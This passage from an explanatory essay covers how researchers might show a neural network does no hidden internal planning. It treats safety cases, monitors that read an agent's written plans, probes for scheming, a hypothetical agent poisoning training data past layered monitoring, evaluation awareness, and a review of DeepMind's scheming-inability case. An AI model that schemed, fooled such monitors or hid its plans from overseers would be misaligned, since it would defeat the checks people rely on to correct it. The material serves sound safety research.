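These are all worst-case results. They show that no efficient method works for every network, assuming that P and NP differ, but a particular trained network may have a structure that makes it easy to check. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it. They also suggest translating the NP-complete versions into logic problems, for which good solvers exist.

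### Whether these results need the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. An AI system at OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Many hardness results assumed the hypothesis, but Adolfi and colleagues' conclusions depend on two other assumptions. The first is that P and NP differ, which remains open. The second, usually written FPT ≠ W[1], implies that some problems stay hard even when a chosen quantity, such as the number of layers, is small.

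The second assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], would follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum explain in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem* that if the hypothesis is true, finding a group of k mutually connected points in a network is not tractable for small k. This problem is a standard example of this kind of hardness. The implication runs only one way, so disproving the hypothesis would remove one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1] but would not prove it false. *Lower bounds for parameterized problems*, a set of lecture slides, lists the two as separate assumptions.

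Without the hypothesis, there is also less reason to think that checking a network must take exponential time. The practical difference may be small. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps instead of 2ⁿ would still need about 10³⁰ steps on a problem of size 10,000.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has made formal proofs much easier to write. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* reports that in May 2026, a system from the company Logical Intelligence took less than a week to translate an AI-written mathematics paper into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A similar system could write the general arguments behind compact proofs and try far more than 102 strategies. It might also find structure in what researchers now treat as noise, which would shorten the proofs.

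Some of the computation would still be needed, because the calculation has to run on the weights. If the errors have no structure, there may also be no short proof to find. Gross and colleagues suggest accepting arguments about typical errors in place of worst-case guarantees, but such arguments could miss planning that occurs only rarely.

A proof checker also doesn't check whether a theorem is about the right property. Amer and colleagues make this point about software, where someone still has to establish what the verification covers even when the code is written automatically. Lean could accept a valid proof that the maze network never compares two routes, and the network could still plan by blocking off dead ends.

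## What a safety argument resting on absence would need

Nobody can yet prove that a large network does not plan, so a developer who wants to rely on that claim has to argue for it from evidence. Engineers in other industries present such arguments in a standard format called a safety case.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Six industries in the UK use them, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the format to advanced AI. They ask a developer to:

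1. describe the whole system and the planned deployment
2. list the unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the server
3. justify any assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the weights
4. divide the system into smaller parts
5. argue that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself
6. argue the same for the parts in combination

Safety arguments fall into four categories, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with reasons to think a diamond is safe from a robber. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). Alternatively, the head of a security service may say that the diamond is safe (deference).

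The claim that a network does no internal planning is more useful in a control argument than in an inability argument. If a model can't plan in its activations, it has to write its plans down, and a monitor can read them and step in. An inability argument would claim that the network cannot work out a harmful plan at all, which is implausible for today's leading language models because they plan well in writing.

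### A case for "no internal planning"

Suppose a company wants to use a language model as a programming agent, with a monitor that reads everything the model writes. The safety case has to show that the agent will not carry out a harmful plan without first writing it down. That takes seven premises:

| | Premise | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harms in question require a plan that the agent works out at run time | Amortized planning may be enough |
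| 2 | The definition of planning covers every mechanism that could produce such a plan | Some planners never compare alternatives |
| 3 | Any such mechanism would exceed the minimum size | A single rare plan could be enough |
| 4 (weakest) | The tests would almost certainly detect any mechanism of that kind and size | It could take a form that nobody has tested for |
| 5 | The tests detected nothing | Researchers may mistake a weak signal for noise |
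| 6 | The test inputs resemble those the agent will receive | Deployment lasts longer and brings stranger inputs |
| 7 | The company deploys the tested weights, and any plan that spans several forward passes appears in text the monitor can read | Retraining changes the weights, and some systems carry hidden states from one pass to the next |

The argument fails if any premise is false. If each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven are true is only 70%. For the company to be 99.9% sure of the conclusion, each premise could have only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being false.

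The company can strengthen most of the premises by claiming less. It can restrict the agent to certain inputs, promise not to retrain it, and leave out harms that need no new plan, although a case that leaves out too much will not justify the deployment. Claiming less doesn't work as well for premise 4. If the company defined planning more narrowly, the tests would miss less of what the definition covers, but the definition would leave out more of what matters, which would weaken premise 2.

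### Ratings and gaps

Clymer and colleagues rated several kinds of argument on three scales. Practicality is how soon a developer could make the argument. Maximum strength is how much assurance it could give. A "strong" argument could reduce the risk to an acceptable level by itself, while a "moderate" one would need support from others. Scalability is how capable a system could become before the argument stopped working.

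| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (control) | Weak to moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Interpretability (trustworthiness) | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring written reasoning (control) | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities (inability) | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak |
| Formal proof (trustworthiness) | Weak | Strong | Strong |

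The control version of the interpretability argument is that no dangerous reasoning happens anywhere in the model. Clymer and colleagues consider this argument strong in principle but hard to make well in practice, because the tools may not work at a high enough resolution. For the trustworthiness version, researchers look only for the reasoning a model would need to fake good behaviour. Clymer and colleagues think this version is slightly easier to make, since researchers know more precisely what they are looking for.

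These ratings date from March 2024, and the tools have improved since then. The concern about resolution still applies, though, because transcoders and parameter decomposition leave errors.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe interpretability arguments against scheming as nascent and mostly not validated. They define scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They see three problems with probes for scheming: researchers lack examples they know to be genuine, a probe may respond to text about deception rather than to deception itself, and nobody has shown that such probes generalize well across tasks.

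The lack of genuine examples would also affect a probe for planning. A researcher could train a copy of the maze network to compare routes, then use the difference between the two networks' activations as a planning detector. If the original already compared routes, the difference would represent something else, and the detector could give a null result even though the original plans.

Balesni and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no access to activations. They would ask a model questions that take several steps, such as which country the composer of a certain song comes from, and count how many steps it can manage without writing anything down. If it can reliably manage only one, it probably cannot work out a scheme in its activations. This would be supporting evidence for a company that relies on a monitor, but it is not enough alone, because a model can fail at a task and still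 contain the mechanism for it, as Leela did on the puzzles it "forgot".

Their worked example of a safety case shows how internal evidence could contribute without having to carry the whole argument. In this hypothetical case, a company worries that an agent might poison training data. Automated monitoring, which combines probes with a second model, misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags. The share that gets past both is

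0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 1.5%

Half of these attacks fail because the agent makes mistakes, so about 0.75% succeed. The imagined judge accepts this. The probes only have to catch enough of the attacks that the other layers would miss, not show that the agent never plans one.

### An argument from absence under review

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case that rests on absence, though not the absence of planning. The company argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacks two abilities it would need. These are the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing relevant facts about its own circumstances and being able to use them. The evidence is that the model did badly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

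Six reviewers spent about four person-months trying to break this argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) sets out three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original does not justify its conclusion. One concerns the tests, one the reliance on human oversight, and one the lack of evidence about the company's own processes.

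The counterargument about the tests is the most relevant to planning. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests check much the same thing, whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. They consider only two of the five stealth tests meaningful support for the claim. They conclude that the results are moderate evidence that the model lacks the specific behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment.

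They also object that the tests record only behaviour, so a model that lacks situational awareness would get the same score as one that has it but does not act on it. DeepMind did not use interpretability to tell the two apart. Internal evidence could help, but it would not answer the other objections, because a set of probes can be just as narrow and repetitive as a set of behavioural tests.

The reviewers also dispute the premise that severe harm requires these abilities. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident involved stealth or required a hidden plan, so premise 1 of the programming agent's case is false for severe harm in general. The company making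 that case would have to limit its claim to harms that require a hidden plan, and cover accidents like these with a separate argument.

The review judges the case as the basis for a deployment decision, although the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind used it that way or meant it as research. They say the gaps in the case reflect the state of the whole field. Their most demanding comparison is with industries where a failure could cause severe harm, which typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of about one in a billion. They say no known method can demonstrate a probability that low by testing a system's behaviour alone.

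About 3 billion trials with no failures are needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. If each trial is an hour-long task, a million copies of an agent could finish them in about four months. It is much harder to show that the trials resemble deployment closely enough for such a low failure rate to hold there too.

An absence claim doesn't necessarily have to reach a failure rate of one in a billion by itself. Three safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases would reach it together if their failures were independent. Independence is a big assumption when all three depend on the same model or the same idea of what a plan looks like.

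### How many planted planners

Premise 4 needs positive controls, which here are networks that contain a planner because a researcher put it there. A researcher can work out how many are needed in the same way as the number of random mazes for an absence claim. A test that detects a share s of all planners will detect all of n independently chosen ones with probability sⁿ, so 95% confidence in a sensitivity above s requires

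n ≥ log(0.05) / log(s)

The number rises if the test misses even one:

| Sensitivity to demonstrate | Planted planners, no misses | Planted planners, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These numbers are achievable for small networks. For a frontier language model, reaching even 299 would mean preparing and examining that many altered copies, although AI agents could do much of the work.

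The main difficulty is that the calculation assumes the planted planners are independent samples of the planners that might really occur. If a test detects all 11 of 11 planted planners, its sensitivity is above 76% with 95% confidence. But if nine of the 11 are near-copies of one another, as with DeepMind's tests of situational awareness, there are only about three independent cases, and the lower bound falls to 37%.

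The guarantee also covers only planners like those planted. Suppose 10% of the planners that might occur are of other kinds, and the test misses all of them. Even if it detects 99% of the rest, its overall sensitivity is only about 89%.

A researcher can at least plant the kinds of planner that previous work has found. The maze network could look ahead along one route, compare several routes, or block off dead ends. It could encode the result linearly or nonlinearly, with or without a backup. These options make 12 combinations, and demonstrating a sensitivity of 99% for each would take 3,588 planted planners in total.

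The planted planners also have to affect few enough mazes. If the absence claim allows planning in up to 1% of mazes, the test has to detect planners that decide the first step in just over 1% of them. Detecting planners that decide it in every maze would be much easier, and would provide little evidence for the claim.

A planner that a researcher inserts may also be tidier than one that emerges in training, so it is better to include some networks that learned to plan because their task required it, such as those that play Sokoban, though researchers know of very few. Planning that a network had learned to hide would be even harder to detect, and a test's results on ordinary inserted planners would not show whether it could find hidden planning.

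### Blind audits and other requirements

Before testing, the researchers should fix the definition of planning, the weights, the inputs and the minimum planner size. Otherwise, if they detected a planner, they could redefine planning to exclude it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An absence claim with a fixed definition is falsifiable, because one planner above the minimum size would refute it.

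The people who run the tests should not know which networks contain planners. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a broadly similar exercise at the company. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

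This is encouraging but only weakly supports an absence claim. All the teams examined the same model, so the exercise provides only one planted case. The teams also knew that something was wrong, which gave them a reason to keep looking until they found it, whereas auditors examining a network that may have nothing wrong with it have to decide when to stop.

A blind audit should therefore mix networks that plan with clean networks, which do not, without telling the auditors how many there are of each. The clean networks are needed because an auditor who reported planning in every network would have a sensitivity of 100%. With 59 clean networks and no false alarms, the researchers could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 5%. They would have to build the clean networks to be incapable of planning, for example from lookup tables, because otherwise they would need some other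 way to know that those networks do not plan.

Clymer and colleagues recommend a similar contest for the argument as a whole, with regulators reviewing every safety case alongside a "risk case" in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. For an absence claim, those experts would look for a planner the developer had missed.

The tests should ablate components together, up to a number that the researchers state in advance. A search that stopped at the top three of the five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B, for example, would have found almost nothing. If the planted planners have at most one backup, finding them does not show that the tests would find a planner with two.

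The researchers should also state which layers, positions and inputs the tests covered, and how much of the computation their tools left unexplained. Coverage of one kind of input may not extend to another. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that an autoencoder found in chat data but that failed to generalize to ordinary web text. Similarly, a planning feature found using computer programs as inputs might not respond when the model plans a poem.

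Finally, the researchers have to repeat the tests whenever the weights change. Barrett and colleagues make this point about DeepMind's case, since developers update their models continually. The researchers also need to repeat at least some of the positive controls, because a probe that reliably detects planners in one version may be less sensitive in another.

If the maze network passed all these tests, its developers could make a claim like this one:

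> In this version of the network, no mechanism of the 12 kinds we tested determines the first step in more than 1% of our generator's mazes of up to 49 cells. Blind auditors found all 299 planted planners of each kind and raised no false alarms on 59 clean networks. They tested every layer and position, and ablated up to five components at once.

This would be far better evidence than researchers have offered for any network so far, but it would give no evidence about kinds of planner beyond those twelve.

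### How much of a network researchers must understand

One way to cover unknown kinds of planner is to understand the whole network, leaving no unexplained part that could contain one. Amodei is optimistic about something close to this. His goal is a check-up, like an MRI scan, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In April 2025, he expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He argues that a model's behaviour doesn't reliably show whether it is deceptive, much as asking people whether they are terrorists doesn't reliably show whether they are.

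Detecting most problems would be very valuable, but it would not show that a particular problem is absent. If "most" meant a sensitivity of 90%, a null result would lower a 50% probability of planning only to about 9%. Coverage is also limited. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts.

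Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he had changed his mind by May 2025. He considers it extremely hard to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception, and asks whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. He suspects that models have a clean, interpretable part and a long tail of messy heuristics, and guesses, though he is not sure, that important abilities such as deception are in the clean part. He does not expect behavioural tests to be highly reliable either, so he recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

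One reply to Nanda is that a developer who understands 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out any mechanism for deception in the remaining 0.1%. The developer would not need to prove anything about the unexplained part, because the absence claim would apply only to a smaller system that researchers fully understand.

Nanda disagrees, given how researchers currently use the word "understand". The exact strengths of an autoencoder's features can carry information that their labels don't mention, and some features don't quite mean what researchers think. A developer who ran only the labelled features could therefore still run a hidden mechanism. Nanda says he might agree if a future, stricter definition of understanding fixed this. Even then, he worries about what might emerge from many heuristics that each make sense individually, as a search emerged from the simple distance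 rule on the 5 by 5 grid. His main concern is whether understanding so much of a model is feasible.

The results so far support him on that last point. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran their small language model on only the pieces their method marked as important, it performed like a model trained with about 12% of the compute, and they had not interpreted all of those pieces. A developer who followed the proposal today would have to accept a much worse model without fully understanding it.

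Internal evidence can be useful without proving absence. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to tasks that researchers can check on today's models. He cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet (whether the model recognizes that it is being tested), where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. If steering can make a model treat a test as real, its behaviour in the test becomes better evidence of how it will behave in deployment. This would support premise 6 of the programming agent's safety case, and it requires showing only that the steering works.

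### Whether non-agentic AI needs the premise

Some researchers hope to avoid the dangers of planning by building AI that is not an agent. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about the world, without having or pursuing goals of its own.

The premise that such a system must not plan internally is too strong. Finding the shortest way out of a maze may require comparing routes, as Google Maps does, and answering a scientific question may require searching through possible explanations. A network that could not search at all would be worse at science and would not obviously be safer.

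This kind of proposal needs the premise that the system does not choose its answers for their effects on the world. Suppose a route-finder falsely reports that a corridor is closed because the report will send the traveller past a red object. The route-finder is dangerous because it selects its answer by where the traveller will end up, not by whether the answer is true. It would be just as dangerous if it had learned to do this without any search.

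This is still an absence claim, but about a different kind of mechanism from planning. It is harder to test in one respect, because a researcher would have to find out what a search is for as well as whether one takes place. The system's design can provide some of the evidence. Balesni and colleagues give the trivial example of GPT-2, whose architecture and training data are enough to show that it cannot process audio. Similarly, developers could train a question-answering system without ever rewarding an answer for what people do after reading it, which would remove one reason for the system to learn to manipulate them. But if the system is a neural network, Hubinger and colleagues' worry about mesa-optimizers still applies, because the network may learn a different objective from the one used in training.
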